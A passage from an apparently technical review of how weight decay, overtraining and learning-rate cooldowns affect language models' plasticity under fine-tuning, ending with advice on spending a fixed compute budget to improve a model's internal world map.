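Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on weight decay and run length in language models, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They compared Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion, pretrained with different amounts of weight decay. They trained models of every size at 20 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-2 also at 140. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, five tests of language and common sense, and one safety task. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a model learns such a task.

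On the reasoning problems, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best fine-tuned results for all four models at 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 gave the best results at 140. Both values are well above the usual 0.1. The weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss was smaller than the one that gave the best fine-tuned results in every case except the 4-billion-parameter model, for which only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 were tried.

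At 140 tokens per parameter, the model with the lowest pretraining loss did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than the two trained with stronger weight decay. Its loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Before fine-tuning, it was also the most accurate on standard benchmarks, at 61%, compared with 60% and 56% for the other two.

Han and colleagues list their batch sizes and learning rates, so readers can calculate the averaging time of each OLMo-2 run at its peak learning rate. The shorter runs lasted about 14,300 steps and the longer ones about 100,000.

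| Tokens per parameter | Weight decay | Averaging time (steps) | Share of the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 175% | The usual default |
| 20 | 0.6 | 4,170 | 29% | Lowest pretraining loss |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2,500 | 17% | Best after fine-tuning |
| 140 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 25% | Lowest pretraining loss |
| 140 | 0.3 | 8,330 | 8% | Best after fine-tuning |
| 140 | 1.0 | 2,500 | 2.5% | Highest loss of the three |

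In the shorter runs, the default decay has little effect because its averaging time is longer than the whole run. Part of the benefit of "stronger" decay at 20 tokens per parameter may therefore come from the default being too weak for a run of that length. Under the square-root rule, the best decay should fall by a factor of 2.6 between the two lengths. For fine-tuning, it would fall from 1.0 to 0.38, which is close to the observed best value of 0.3. For pretraining loss, it would fall from 0.6 to 0.23, but 0.1 did slightly better than 0.3. With so few values tested, neither comparison is much evidence for or against the rule.

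Han and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each text, to decode either whether a film review was positive or negative or which of four topics a news article was about. Probe accuracy tended to rise with weight decay at every layer, in all five groups of models. These labels describe a whole text, unlike a world state such as the position of a disc or a taxi, which changes with each token according to a rule. Much of a review's sentiment can also be inferred from its vocabulary. The result shows that weight decay can make information easier to decode linearly, which might help a linear probe find a board, but it is not evidence that the network tracks a board better.

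Han and colleagues also found that a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the matrices that determine which earlier positions an attention head attends to. They suggest that this prevents the model from fitting noise. In a network that has to distinguish thousands of street corners, however, it might also remove distinctions needed for the map.

The comparison between the two training lengths has some weaknesses. The shorter runs used a cosine schedule and the longer ones warmup-stable-decay, so run length may not be the only reason the best weight decay changed. Han and colleagues also trained few models at 140 tokens per parameter, and took the one with a weight decay of 0.1 from an earlier study, so it could differ in other ways. The effect at 20 tokens per parameter is better established, because it held across three pretraining learning rates and across 216 fine-tuned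 models with different fine-tuning settings.

### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. They found no such decline in OLMo-7B, also at up to 3 trillion tokens.

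To find the cause, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns its features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise of variance γ² in the weights now disturbs that feature too, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. The change in the loss of the noisy network is

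$$\big(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma\big)\,\sigma$$

If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, but learning a feature of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Longer training adds weaker features, so beyond some point it makes the network perform worse when its weights are disturbed.

Three replies in 2026 put more of the blame on the learning rate. Their argument uses sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

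$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. The learning rate limits how sharp a solution gradient descent can stay in. In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηs, so the weight moves away from its best value if the curvature s exceeds 2/η. Lowering η raises this limit and lets the network settle in a sharper place.

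Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness across the checkpoints of five language models. In the two trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the cooldown. In SmolLM3, one of these two models, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

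Yano and colleagues tested the remedy of leaving out the cooldown. Their models with 1 and 8 billion parameters ended pretraining with losses 0.071 and 0.127 higher than the best models trained with a cooldown, but scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. The 1-billion-parameter model's gain was 0.7 points when it was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A constant learning rate also keeps weight decay at full strength until the end of training, so weight decay may have contributed to these gains.

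A compromise is to shorten the cooldown. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) got the lowest pretraining loss with a cooldown of 20% of the run. A 5% cooldown, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old ones. They also tested an optimiser that penalises sharpness directly, which reduced forgetting by 80% after fine-tuning on code. Models trained with it still forgot less than others with equal pretraining loss, so it was not just acting like early stopping. The optimiser roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but using it only late in training kept much of the benefit.

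The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. Watts and colleagues found the same with standard training on complete cosine schedules. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effects of learning rate and training length.

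These studies measured text loss and benchmark scores, so they are only indirectly relevant to world models. In the linear theory, the model learns the weakest features last, and they do the least to offset the added sensitivity. The taxi model learned to distinguish similar corners late, so those distinctions might be the first to fail during fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tested this, but one could add the same noise to early and late taxi checkpoints and count how many intersections a new probe can still decode.

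### How to spend one budget

A trainer who has 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations and wants the best possible internal map should first make the data more varied, because this takes no extra compute at a given number of tokens. The taxi model learned a far better map from random walks than from noisy shortest paths, though the type of route may have mattered as much as the variety. A program can generate varied data cheaply for games and maps, but for ordinary text such data may be the largest expense.

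Training for more steps on a fixed compute budget requires a smaller model, for example one with 500 million parameters trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. This is worthwhile if position edits and detour scores are still improving when the larger model's run ends, as they were in the taxi model long after its legal turns had levelled off. The smaller model is a poor choice, however, if it can't store the whole map or if the extra steps only repeat a small dataset that it can memorise. Problems with fine-tuning are a weaker objection here, because they appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 80 in this example.

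Stronger weight decay adds no compute per step, but the evidence that it helps a world model is indirect. The averaging time can suggest a range to search. For a run of 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, the averaging times that worked best for OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter, measured as shares of the run, correspond to a weight decay of about 0.6 to 1.0. Rare positions still need to be scored separately. Timing may also matter, since in Ali's small transformers, applying decay for a well-chosen quarter of the run worked as well as applying it throughout.

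An auxiliary loss is the least certain choice. A probe loss adds very little compute, and it helped the Flappy Bird network about as much as doubling the model's size, but it did little for the chess transformers. Latent prediction needs no labels, but a horizon of eight slowed the training of Teoh and colleagues' language models considerably. A horizon of one is therefore the better first test when compute is the main constraint, though a long horizon makes more sense if the main constraint is data.

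The trainer can compare these options with small pilot runs. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model with 100 million parameters needs 1% as much as one with 1 billion. Ten such runs would use a tenth of the budget. That is enough to try two data mixtures, a few strengths of weight decay and one auxiliary loss, each with its own cooldown and newly fitted probes and edits. The ranking may differ between small and large models, so it would be worth repeating the best two settings at an intermediate size before the main run.
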